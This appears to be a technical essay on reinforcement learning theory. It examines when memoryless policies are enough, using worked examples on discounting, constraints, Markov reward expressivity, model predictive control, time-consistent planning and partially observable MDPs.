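*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a penalty for variance. The agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses another 0 or 1. If the goal is to maximize the mean of the total minus $\lambda$ times its variance, and $\lambda$ is above 2, the best choice is the opposite of the first number, which makes the total always 1. A memoryless agent can't do this because its choice can't depend on the first number.

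In both examples the agent needs the total so far. With discounting, the equivalent quantity is what Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the stock. They credit Bäuerle and Ott with introducing it in 2011 for a goal that concerns the average of the worst outcomes. If $r_{t+1}$ is the reward for the action at time $t$, the stock changes by

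$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}.$$

At any time $t$, the stock plus the discounted return still to come equals $\gamma^{-t}$ times the sum of the starting stock and the whole return. For a target return of 4, we set the starting stock to −4. Multiplying by $\gamma^{-t}$ doesn't change the sign of that sum, so the run meets the target exactly when the stock plus the return still to come is at least zero. The agent can therefore aim at the target knowing only the state and the stock. It also needs a clock for goals where the factor $\gamma^{-t}$ matters.

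Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a learning agent that takes the stock as an input, and tested it on the video game Pong. They could make a single trained agent aim for different final scores by setting the starting stock.

### Constraints and several objectives

A limit on an expected total does not require memory. The stationary imitator may have to randomise, but it has the same visit frequencies as the agent it copies, so it has the same expected sum for every reward function, including one that counts damage.

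Suppose an agent works each day for one of two clients. Each day's work is worth 1 to the client who receives it, and the goal is to make the smaller of the two expected discounted totals as large as possible. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two totals add up to 10. If the agent chooses the client by tossing a fair coin each day, each client's expected total is 5.

Without randomising, the agent needs memory again. A stationary deterministic agent works for the same client forever and leaves the other with nothing. Alternating between the clients takes one bit of memory and gives them 5.26 and 4.74. Repeating the four-day pattern A, B, B, A takes two bits and gives them 5.03 and 4.97. No deterministic agent with finite memory can give each client exactly 5, because its pattern eventually repeats, and equality would then make 9/10 a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients and a constant term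 of 1 or −1, which is impossible.

Delgrange and colleagues report that policies that cannot randomise can, in general, need arbitrarily large memory. There are still practical reasons to ban randomisation, since a randomising system is harder to debug and people often object to random choices in medicine. Banning both randomisation and memory also makes planning harder. With two objectives, deciding whether a deterministic stationary policy can achieve given levels of both is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. When policies may use memory and randomise, an efficient method exists for any fixed number of objectives.

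Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use an example much like the choice between clients to argue that maximising the smaller of two totals may require a policy that looks at past rewards. This is true if the agent can't randomise, or if the goal is to raise the smaller total in each individual run. But they define the goal by expected totals and allow randomised policies, so the imitation argument gives a stationary policy that does equally well.

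Randomising can't replace memory when a limit has to hold in every run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that can go left, which gives a reward but causes one unit of damage, or right, which ends the task. If it may cause at most $\Delta$ units of damage, it should go left $\Delta$ times and then right. A stationary policy with any chance of going left has some chance of doing so too often, so the only permitted stationary policy is to go right immediately. Adding the remaining damage allowance to the state makes stationary policies sufficient again.

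The same thing happens in fetch-and-fit if we forbid the agent from dropping more than one part. A stationary policy that sometimes fits fast could lead to two drops, so the best permitted stationary policy always fits carefully. Its value from A is 0.744. If the state includes the number of drops still allowed, the best policy fits fast until the first drop and carefully after that, and its value from A is 0.764.

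### Long-run averages with infinitely many states

An agent that wants the highest long-run average reward may need memory when there are infinitely many states, unlike in a finite MDP. For example, suppose an agent is on a ladder with rungs 1, 2, 3 and so on. On rung $i$, it can stay and receive $1 - 1/i$, or climb to the next rung and receive nothing. A deterministic stationary agent either stops on some rung $i$ and averages $1 - 1/i$, or climbs forever and averages 0. An agent that counts how many times it has stayed on a rung can stay $i$ times on rung $i$ before climbing. It then spends a shrinking share of its time climbing, so its average approaches 1.

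The stationary agent can bring its average as close to 1 as it likes by stopping on a high enough rung. If it may randomise, it can reach an average of 1 by staying on rung $i$ with probability $1-1/i$. The example shows only that there may be no best deterministic stationary policy, even when a policy with memory attains the best average.

Kadota (1979), in *Countable State Markovian Decision Processes Under the Doeblin Conditions*, cites Derman for the general failure and gives conditions that rule it out. The main condition is that for every stationary policy there are a finite set of states, a number of steps and a positive probability such that, wherever the agent starts, it will be in that set after that many steps with at least that probability. The ladder fails this condition because an agent that always climbs leaves every finite set for good. With a further requirement limiting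 how much this behaviour varies between policies, Kadota proves that some stationary policy is optimal even when compared with policies that use memory.

### Options already turned down

All of these goals rank any two outcomes or treat them as equally good. Some people think certain values, such as justice and mercy, can't be compared. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a reward function can't represent a goal under which some outcomes can't be compared, because any two numbers can be.

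An agent with gaps in its preferences can trade itself into a worse position. Suppose it prefers 11 coins to 10, and has no preference between a painting and either sum. It swaps 11 coins for the painting and then the painting for 10 coins. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with one coin fewer. It can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has given up. When it has the painting and someone offers 10 coins, the right answer depends on whether it once had 11, so the state must include the options it has given up. An agent without memory could instead refuse every swap that isn't a definite improvement, but it would then have to keep the painting even if it had never had any coins.

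### Goals that no reward on states and actions expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey with a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current state and action or the transition between states. They defined a task as a set of acceptable deterministic policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of runs of a fixed length. For each definition, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

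One of their examples is a robot on a grid that sees its position and may move in any direction, as long as it always keeps to that direction. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. A reward expresses the task if these four are optimal from the start and all others are worse. Such a reward may not exist, for a reason that is easier to see in a smaller task with two states and two actions, where the agent should use a different action in each state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both actions are optimal in both states. A policy that uses the same action in both states is then optimal too, although it isn't acceptable.

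The result shows a limit on what rewards can express, rather than a need for memory. Every acceptable policy in these examples is memoryless, and the robot can do its task perfectly by always going left. But the designer can't use a reward to permit all four directions while ruling out mixtures of them. The robot would need memory if the instruction were "keep going the way you were first pushed", unless its state showed which way that was.

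Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and checked each set with an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

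*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes, however, that a designer can always express a task that is a single deterministic memoryless policy, by giving a reward of 1 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 when it doesn't. Skalse and Abate think this test is too weak. In a complex environment a learner rarely finds the best policy, so they think the reward should also rank the imperfect ones correctly. By their stricter test, a single Markov reward can replace several objectives only if the designer wants a weighted sum of them.

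Bowling and colleagues reply to Abel and colleagues by starting from preferences over histories instead of policies. If these satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, every history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and the designer can pay the agent for each step by the change in utility that it brings. In this sense a suitable reward always exists, but computing it may take a complete record of the past. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, they need a fifth axiom. It is equivalent to

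$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t$ is a single step, $h$ is everything that follows, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. A step can change how much the rest of the run matters, but it can't reverse the order of two continuations. The two-door goal breaks this axiom, because going right is the better continuation after a trip to the left and the worse one after a trip to the right. The task with a different action in each state breaks it too. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel and others removes the problem in that task by enlarging the state.

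### How much memory a goal needs

The equation suggests that, in general, an agent needs to remember only the smallest summary of the past that, when added to the state, turns its goal into a goal about states. If two histories end in the same state and the goal ranks everything the agent could do next in the same way after both, the agent can ignore the difference between them, and we can put them in the same group. An agent that knows the current state and the group can rank all its options. In the two-door example the groups are the combinations of flags, and in the three-round game they are the possible totals.

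A goal can be about the past and still put all histories in one group. Economists often model caution with an exponential utility, in which a total of $x$ is worth $-e^{-\alpha x}$ for some positive $\alpha$. If the agent has $x$ already and goes on to earn $y$, the result is worth

$$-e^{-\alpha(x+y)} = e^{-\alpha x}\left(-e^{-\alpha y}\right).$$

If a risk-averse agent maximizes the expected exponential utility of its total reward, without discounting, the reward it has already collected multiplies the value of every continuation by the same positive number. This doesn't change which continuation is best, so the agent can pursue the goal without knowing its total so far, even though Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards can't express this kind of risk aversion.

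The grouping gives an upper limit on the memory needed, and in a particular environment the agent may need less. The opening section gave "fit the part without ever having dropped one" as a goal that no reward on A, B and End expresses. Adding one flag to the state, "has dropped a part", turns it into an ordinary reward goal. Before any drop, fitting fast is worth 0.8, because a drop makes success impossible, and always fitting carefully is worth 0.909. After a drop, the agent's choice makes no difference. The best policy is therefore to fit carefully every time, which an agent can do without the flag.

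Whether a Markov reward can express a goal is a poor guide to whether that goal needs memory. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) list eleven ways of specifying goals and class eight of them as more expressive than Markov reward. Two of those eight, long-run average reward and Blackwell optimality, don't require memory in a finite MDP.

It is harder to say how many real instructions need memory. *DeepDFA* (2026) cites an observation by Littman and colleagues that many natural tasks are non-Markovian, but whether a task is non-Markovian depends on what the state includes. An agent told to "water every plant" must remember which plants it has watered if it sees only its own location, but not if it can see which soil is wet. "Spend at most £50" needs a running total, unless the agent started with exactly £50 in its wallet. "Don't ask anyone twice" is harder to follow without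 memory, because asking usually leaves no visible mark.

When an instruction needs a record, the record can be short. Suppose an agent has 20 steps to run three errands in any order, with a budget of 10 coins that it spends one at a time. It needs to track the steps left, the errands done and the coins left. That makes $20 \times 8 \times 11 = 1760$ combinations, which fit in 11 bits.

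## Where are the goal and the plan kept if the planner remembers nothing?

A memoryless agent's goal can be in its policy, in the reward function it plans with, or in an instruction it receives at every planning cycle (one call to a planner, from reading the situation to issuing an action or plan). The state of the world records the agent's progress towards the goal.

In fetch-and-fit, the agent needs only the list "in A, fetch; in B, fit fast", which doesn't include a reward. Whoever computed the list used the goal to do so, so the agent doesn't need to store the goal separately. But the list is fixed. If fast fitting came to succeed only 60% of the time, careful fitting would be better, but an agent following the list would still fit fast. A planner that has the reward function and a model of the world can compute a new list once someone corrects the model. A car's route planner can also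 take its destination as an input on every cycle, so the driver can change the goal at any time.

The sufficiency theorem compares policies for one fixed reward function. If the goal varies from run to run, the agent needs access to its current goal. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, with one prize three steps to the left and another three steps to the right. Picking up a prize takes one further action, gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a prize three steps away has a discounted value of $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

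Now suppose only one of the prizes is real, and each is equally likely to be the real one. A supervisor names it once, while a gate still holds the agent in the middle. When the gate opens, an agent that sees only its position can't tell which way to go. It finds the real prize at most half the time, so its expected return from that moment is at most 0.365. If the supervisor repeats the name every cycle, the state becomes a pair of position and name, and the agent can earn 0.729.

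Without the gate, naming the prize once would be enough. The agent could step towards it in the same cycle and then reach it by following the rule "keep walking away from the middle", because its position would record the instruction.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Because memory and horizon are independent, they can combine in four ways.

| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Remembers nothing** | A thermostat turns the heating on because the room is cold now. | A route planner reads the car's position and destination and plans the remaining 500 km. |
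| **Remembers the past** | A music service uses years of listening history to choose the one song you are most likely to play next. | A doctor uses a patient's record to plan a year of treatment. |

Suppose the agent in fetch-and-fit can also idle in state A for a reward of 0.01 per step. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ counts only the next reward, which is 0.01 for idling and 0 for fetching, so it idles forever. A complete record of its past would not change this, because the next reward depends only on the current state and action. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ and no memory fetches the part, because fetching gives a discounted return of 0.768 and idling forever gives only 0.1.

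A memoryless agent can look much further ahead than this. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.366, slightly more than that of a reward 10 steps away with $\gamma = 0.9$.

### When a new plan continues the old one

Many planners produce a whole sequence of actions. If a planner always finds the best plan, an agent that carries out the first action and then plans again from scratch has no reason to abandon what it began. This follows from Bellman's principle of optimality. Suppose the agent has carried out the first action of a best plan. If some other plan were better from the new state than the rest of the original, the agent could have switched to it after the first action and done better from the start, which is impossible because the original plan was already the best. The rest of the original plan is therefore one of the best plans from the new state, and a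 fresh planner will find either that plan or another that is equally good.

In a random environment, the same argument applies to every state that the first action might lead to. The plan is then a policy, because the right second action may depend on which state the first one led to.

Suppose both prizes in the corridor are real again. At the start they are worth 0.729 each, so the planner may choose either. If the agent steps right, the right-hand prize is two steps away and worth 0.81, while the left-hand prize is four steps away and worth 0.656. Because the agent's position has changed, the next planning cycle will choose right again, even though it has no record of the first choice.

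The planner also drops this commitment when it should. If a gust of wind carries the agent two steps left, from just right of the middle to just left of it, a fresh planner heads for the left-hand prize, with an expected value of 0.81. Sticking to a stored plan of going right would give only 0.656.

### Receding-horizon control

Control engineers use this kind of replanning in receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control. At each cycle, the controller reads the current state and computes the best sequence of $N$ actions from it. It carries out the first action, discards the others, and starts again from the new state. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) traces the idea to a 1963 paper and its first successes to chemical process control in the 1970s, where changes were slow enough for the algorithms to keep up. Model predictive control is now one of the most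 popular modern control methods in industry.

The goal is usually to bring the system to a target state and keep it there, and the controller stores this goal as a cost for each step away from the target. However, a plan of $N$ steps leaves out the costs after step $N$. One remedy is to add a terminal cost, which stands in for those later costs, and to require every plan to end in a chosen set of states around the target. From each state in this set, some action must keep the system in the set and lower the terminal cost by at least the cost of that step.

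With this condition in place, the rest of the old plan, followed by one more such action, is always an acceptable new plan. Its predicted cost is no more than the old prediction minus the cost of the step just taken. The controller doesn't need to remember this plan, since it searches all acceptable plans and will find this one or a better one. Grüne shows that the system then converges to the target, and that the total cost of the run is no more than the predicted cost of the first plan. Discarding the plan therefore does no harm relative to that prediction, provided that the model is accurate and the controller can observe or reconstruct the full state.

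The terminal cost can also let a short search account for costs beyond its last step. If it equals the optimal cost of continuing from the plan's last state, the controller needs to search only one step ahead.

The other remedy is a longer plan. Suppose that from any state, the lowest total cost over any number of steps up to $N$ is at most $C$ times the lowest cost of a single step. Grüne gives a formula that in this case reduces to

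$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(C-1)^N}{C^{N-1} - (C-1)^{N-1}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, the controller brings the system to the target at a cost of at most $1/\alpha$ times the optimum. For $C = 2$, three-step plans are enough to guarantee this, and five-step plans bring the cost within about 7% of the optimum. For $C = 5$, the guarantee requires nine steps.

A controller that doesn't look far enough ahead can also reach a state from which no plan is acceptable. For example, it might drive a car so fast that when a wall comes within its horizon, the car can't stop in time. A record of earlier plans wouldn't help, because those plans ignored the wall too.

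### Ties that never resolve

The principle of optimality leaves open what happens when a fresh planner finds a different plan that is equally good. With discounting, this is harmless. If the planner takes one of the best actions at every step, then for any number of steps $n$,

$$v^*(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t r_{A_t}(S_t)\right] + \gamma^n\, \mathbb{E}\left[v^*(S_n)\right].$$

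The first term is the reward the agent expects to collect in $n$ steps, and the second is the value it could still collect afterwards. In a finite MDP the second term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the agent eventually collects the optimal value, even if it breaks ties differently at each cycle.

Without discounting, the second term may never shrink. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait for a step and face the same choice again. Both options are worth 1, because an agent that waits can still take the reward later. A planner that breaks the tie in favour of waiting will wait at every step and never collect the reward, even though it correctly calculates each time that it can still get 1.

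*Convergent Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk, 1975) gives two conditions that an optimal policy must meet in such problems. It must be "conserving", meaning that each action preserves the optimal value, and "equalizing", meaning that the expected value still to come tends to zero. Waiting forever is conserving but not equalizing. Hordijk also shows that some stationary policy is optimal if there are finitely many states and actions and the total of absolute rewards is finite under every policy. Here that memoryless policy is to take the reward immediately, but a planner can miss it by checking only that each action preserves the optimal value.

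A stored plan would fix this. "Wait twice, then take the reward" is an optimal plan, and an agent that followed it to the end would collect 1. A record of the past would not be enough by itself, because the two options remain tied however long the agent has waited. The problem can also be fixed without memory. The planner can prefer whichever option finishes sooner, or it can toss a coin at every cycle, in which case it eventually takes the reward with probability 1. A fixed deadline also works if the agent can see the time, because waiting on the last step is worth 0. It doesn't help to always plan ten steps ahead from the current step, because the agent then never reaches the last step.

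Even with discounting, a planner can fail in much the same way if its estimates are slightly wrong. With $\gamma = 0.999$, waiting one step is worth 0.999, so a planner that overestimates the value of waiting by more than 0.001 will wait forever. One of Light's results implies that a stationary policy whose actions are always within $c$ of the best loses at most $c/(1-\gamma)$ in total. For $c = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, this limit is 1, which is what the waiting agent loses.

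### Discounting that makes later cycles disagree

Suppose a planner gives full weight to a reward today and half weight to any later reward, however distant. On day zero, it expects a choice between 6 on day one and 10 on day two. These are worth 3 and 5 to it, so it plans to wait for the 10. On day one, the 6 has full weight and the 10 is still worth 5, so it takes the 6. It changes its choice even though nothing unexpected has happened and it hasn't miscalculated. By the weights it used on day zero, it ends up with 3 instead of 5.

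Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, analysed this problem for a person who spreads consumption over time and may reconsider the plan at any moment. He found that when the weight of a future pleasure depends on its distance from the present, the person will keep to every such plan only if the weight falls at a constant rate, as it does in the discounting used in MDPs. Weights that depend on the calendar date don't cause reversals. For example, someone who values champagne more on their birthday gives it the same extra weight a month before as on the day itself.

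Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the result to planners whose discounting may change with age. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that a planner at time $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$. They call the weights time-consistent if, in every environment, plans made at different times agree about what to do from then on. They prove that this holds exactly when

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \qquad \text{for all } t \ge k,$$

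where $\alpha_k$ is a number that doesn't depend on $t$. At each cycle the planner may scale all its weights up or down together, but it must not change their ratios. If it did, we could always find a pair of rewards that it would rank one way now and the other way later. In the example, days one and two have equal weights on day zero, but on day one the ratio is 2 to 1. Since 10/6 is between these ratios, the planner reverses its choice.

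A planner that can't tell what time it is can weigh a reward only by its delay. Suppose it gives weight $f(n)$ to a reward $n$ steps away. One step later, rewards that were $n$ and $n+1$ steps away are $n-1$ and $n$ steps away, so consistency requires

$$\frac{f(n+1)}{f(n)} = \frac{f(n)}{f(n-1)}.$$

The ratio must therefore be the same at every delay, so $f(n)$ is proportional to $\gamma^n$. Only geometric discounting lets a planner work with neither a clock nor a stored plan.

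A planner with a clock can also count all rewards equally up to a fixed date and ignore anything later. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes another such scheme, which gives a reward at time $t$ the weight $t^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta > 1$. This is also time-consistent, and the planner looks further ahead as time passes. With $\beta = 2$, about half the remaining weight at time $k$ is in the next $k$ steps. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its theory from geometric discounting to time-consistent discount sequences that decay faster.

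People often reverse their choices in the way Strotz described. Lattimore and Hutter cite a finding that many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but prefer \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow. Economists often model this with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward $n$ days away by a weight such as $1/(1+0.2n)$. With that weight, \$110 in 31 days is worth \$15.28 and \$100 in 30 days is worth \$14.29, but \$110 tomorrow is worth only \$91.67, less than \$100 today.

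A stored plan prevents such reversals only if it is binding. If the planner wrote "wait for the 10" on day zero and read the note on day one, it would still prefer the 6. It would need some way to rule out taking the 6, and on day zero it would give up as much as 2 to get one. Strotz called this precommitment, and gave the example of having his salary paid over twelve months rather than nine, although this lost him interest he could have used. He thought uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities kept people from precommitting more often. For example, a planner that has ruled out taking the 6 gets nothing if the 10 is no longer available on day two.

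His other strategy, consistent planning, is to choose only among plans one will actually follow. Suppose the planner could also take 4 on day zero. If it trusts its own plan, it waits, because it expects the 10 and values it at 5. If it predicts its choice on day one, it knows that waiting will bring only the 6, which is worth 3 now, so it takes the 4. The planner must predict later cycles correctly, but it doesn't need to remember earlier ones.

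### Horizons that move with the planner

A receding-horizon planner that counts the next $H$ rewards equally and ignores the rest is also time-inconsistent, because new rewards keep entering its horizon. Lattimore and Hutter show how badly this can turn out with an example in which an agent can either stop and collect a single reward or continue and collect a slightly larger one later.

| Step | Reward for stopping now | Reward for stopping one step later | Value at the start of stopping at this step, with γ = 0.9 |
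|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.608 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.583 |

A planner with $H = 2$ compares the second and third columns. At every step it plans to continue once and then stop, so it never stops and receives nothing. A planner with geometric discounting and $\gamma = 0.9$ plans to stop at step 3 and does so when it gets there, because stopping is then worth 0.75 and continuing for one more step is worth $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$.

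If the first planner had stored its plan and followed it, it would have stopped at step 2 and received 0.667. Consistent planning also works here, but only if the cycles agree on a convention, either stopping at odd-numbered steps and continuing at even-numbered ones, or the reverse. Under either convention, a planner that expects the next cycle to stop does better by continuing. If it expects the next cycle to continue, it stops, because the reward after that is beyond its horizon. But if every cycle expects the next one to stop, they all continue. A fixed policy can contain the convention, so the agent doesn't need to remember anything as long as the state shows which step it is on.

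Programs that play board games often use a fixed horizon, stopping their search at a set depth. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble, presumably because most strategic games don't have rewards like those in their example. They also prove that the loss, measured by the weights of the first cycle, is limited by the total change in weights between cycles, so planners with nearly consistent weights lose little. Cutting off geometric discounting after many steps therefore does little harm. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards between 0 and 1, and a cut-off after 100 steps, their bound gives a loss below 0.001.

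### Noisy planners

Real planners often estimate values by sampling or approximation, so two planning cycles may give different answers in the same state. Suppose the planner in the corridor estimates each prize's value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. After one step to the right, the true values differ by 0.154, and the planner has about a 14% chance of turning back. After two steps, the difference is 0.310, and the chance falls to 1.4%. Overall, the agent has a 15% chance of turning back at least once before it picks up the prize it first headed for.

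Distant goals make this much worse. If the prizes were 30 steps away on each side, their values would differ by only 0.009 after one step to the right, and the same errors would turn the agent back 47% of the time. It would wander around the middle of the corridor for a long time. If the planner instead makes the same error every time the agent is on a given square, the agent may keep stepping right from the middle and back again forever.

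In this case, a stored plan can help even if the planner is free to abandon it. Suppose the planner remembers which prize it chose last and switches only if the other one's estimate is at least 0.3 higher. In the short corridor, this cuts the chance of turning back after one step from 14% to less than 0.1%. But if the wind then blows the agent across the middle, the planner will stick to the prize that is now farther away about 85% of the time, although the nearer one is worth 0.154 more.

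The planner could remember its estimates instead of its choice. If it estimated values for the whole corridor in each cycle and averaged them over 25 cycles, independent errors would shrink to a fifth of their size. The state still contains everything relevant to the decision, so this memory only saves the planner from repeating calculations. A memoryless planner could get the same accuracy by doing 25 times as much work in each cycle.

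## How much does a memoryless agent lose when part of the state is hidden?

When part of the state is hidden, an agent without memory can lose reward that more computation can't recover. Depending on the environment, it may lose nothing or do almost as badly as possible.

The standard model of hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an MDP, but instead of seeing the state $s$, the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $q(o \mid s)$. Memoryless policies have trouble with aliasing, where different states can produce the same observation. In the opening section, we aliased A and B when we merged them into the situation "unfinished".

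### Two states that look the same

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states, two actions and only one observation, so the agent always sees the same thing. The right action is A in one state and B in the other. Taking the right action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while taking the wrong one gives a reward of $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is.

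Suppose $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent knows that it starts in the state where A is right. If it remembers its last action, it can alternate between A and B and receive 1 at every step, for a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. A memoryless agent that always chooses A receives 1 once and then gets stuck in the other state, where A is wrong. Its return is

$$1 - \frac{0.9}{1-0.9} = -8.$$

Always choosing B gives −10, so a deterministic memoryless agent can get at most −8. Choosing by a fair coin toss at every step gives 0.

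Because the agent knows where it starts, it can do slightly better than the coin. If it chooses A with probability $p$, its return is $10(2p-1)(1-1.8p)$, which peaks at about 0.03 near $p = 0.53$. Singh and colleagues give 0 as the best randomised result, which is exact when both starts are equally likely.

Confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss, because multiplying $R$ by a thousand multiplies all these returns by a thousand. Scaling by itself only changes the units, though. The return of −8 is more telling because it is close to −10, the worst possible here. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect, in general, that ordinary learning methods will get only a little worse when a little of the state is hidden.

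Hidden state can also make the best memoryless policy depend on the starting point, which never happens in a finite discounted MDP. Singh and colleagues describe a fork that looks the same from two starts. Action A gains 100 after one start and loses 100 after the other, so making A more likely raises the expected return from one start and lowers it from the other. They recommend judging memoryless policies by long-run average reward, which doesn't depend on the start as long as the agent's long-run behaviour doesn't.

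### The absent-minded driver

Economists know the same difficulty from a story in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver must take the second highway exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one. Piccione and Rubinstein assume he has no external aid, since even a mark on the dashboard would get him home.

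With memory he earns 4. If he must follow a fixed rule, he can always exit and earn 0, or never exit and earn 1. If he drives on with probability $p$ at each exit, he expects

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is largest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Randomising therefore recovers 1/3 of a point out of the 3 points he loses by forgetting.

The coin helps because the driver needs different actions at the two exits but has to use the same rule at both. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can beat every fixed rule only if the agent can face the same choice more than once in a run and can't tell the occasions apart. If it faces each choice at most once, the expected payoff is linear in each probability, so the agent can always move that probability to 0 or 1 without lowering the payoff.

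In a fully observed discounted MDP, the same action is best every time the agent visits a given state, so the agent has no reason to randomize.

An agent with a clock doesn't need to randomise, because it never sees the same observation at the same time twice. Sinha and Mahajan (2024) prove in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* that when policies may depend on time, randomising does not improve on the best deterministic one. In one of their examples, an agent moves along a row of cells. The correct action gives a reward of 1 and moves it forward, and the wrong one gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. The agent sees only which of two colours its cell has, and the cells that require one of the actions are farther and farther apart. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the best deterministic memoryless policy earns 4.02, and randomising hardly improves on it. An agent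 with a clock earns 10, because as long as it acts correctly, the time determines which cell it is in.

### Replanning without knowing where you are

In a fully observed MDP, a planner that starts afresh at each cycle has no reason to abandon a best plan. The driver does seem to have one. Suppose he sets out intending to drive on with probability 2/3. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so when he sees an exit, he may reason that it is the first with probability $1/(1+2/3) = 0.6$. If he now chooses a new $p$ for this exit and any later one, he will want to maximise

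$$0.6\,(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3p),$$

which gives $p = 1/3$ instead of 2/3. The only probability that he would not want to change in this way is 4/9. A driver who settles on it earns about 1.19 per trip, less than the 1.33 he would earn by sticking to his original plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein consider a possible resolution in which the driver chooses only for the exit in front of him and treats his behaviour at any other exit as fixed. If he expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit, then leaving and driving on both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. They find both ways of reasoning plausible, but neither valid in every case. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a reply to them, argues that the considerations before and during the trip differ, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency.

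The best memoryless rule averages 4/3 per trip, whichever side is right about the philosophy. A designer can find this rule by comparing whole trips in advance, but a planner that recomputes its policy at each observation may not find it, even if it calculates correctly.

### Belief states

An agent with memory can deal with hidden state by keeping track of how likely each state is. These probabilities form its belief state $b$. After the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

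$$b'(s') = \frac{q(o \mid s')\sum_s P_a(s,s')\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} q(o \mid s'')\sum_s P_a(s,s'')\,b(s)}.$$

The sum in the numerator predicts the next state from the old belief, and the factor $q(o \mid s')$ corrects that prediction using what the agent saw. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If the agent in fetch-and-fit sees only whether the task is finished, its belief while the task is unfinished is one number $h$, the probability that it holds a part. At the start, $h$ is 0. A fetch raises $h$ to $h + (1-h)/2$. A fast fit that doesn't finish the task resets $h$ to 0, because the agent either had no part or has just dropped it. A careful fit that doesn't finish the task lowers $h$ to $(h/2)/(1-h/2)$, so 0.75 becomes 0.6.

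Beliefs form their own MDP. The expected reward for an action is the average of $r_a(s)$ weighted by $b(s)$. The probabilities of the next observation, and therefore of the next belief, also depend only on the current belief and the action. The agent can reach only countably many beliefs from a known starting belief, and it has finitely many actions at each, so the earlier contraction argument still works. Therefore, some policy that depends only on the current belief is optimal among all policies that use the full history.

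Sinha and Mahajan state this more generally. They consider any summary of the past that the agent can update from the summary's previous value, the last action and the new observation. If the summary is enough to predict the next reward and its own next value, no policy does better than the best one that uses only the summary. The belief state always meets these conditions, and some problems have simpler summaries that do too.

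In the hidden-hand version of fetch-and-fit, the optimal policy is to fetch when $h$ is below about 0.43 and to fit fast otherwise. An agent that starts without a part therefore fetches once, tries to fit, and repeats this until it succeeds. The table compares this agent with agents that know more and agents that know less.

| What the agent can use | Best policy | Value from A (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
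| whether it holds a part | fetch if empty-handed, otherwise fit fast | 0.768 |
| its belief | fetch and fit fast alternately | 0.700 |
| only "unfinished", with randomising | fetch with probability 0.575, otherwise fit fast | 0.574 |
| only "unfinished", without randomising | any single action | 0 |

The agent loses about 0.07 because it can't see its hand, and no amount of memory can recover that loss. It loses about 0.13 more because it has no memory, even if it randomizes its actions with the best possible probabilities.

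### Who carries the belief forward?

The policy over beliefs is memoryless, but computing $b'$ requires $b$, so something has to store $b$ until the next step. Suppose a separate program tracks $h$ and gives it to the planner at every cycle. The whole system then has memory even though the planner has none. Without the tracker, the planner's best value falls from 0.700 to 0.574. The planner's performance therefore depends on how well its input summarises the past.

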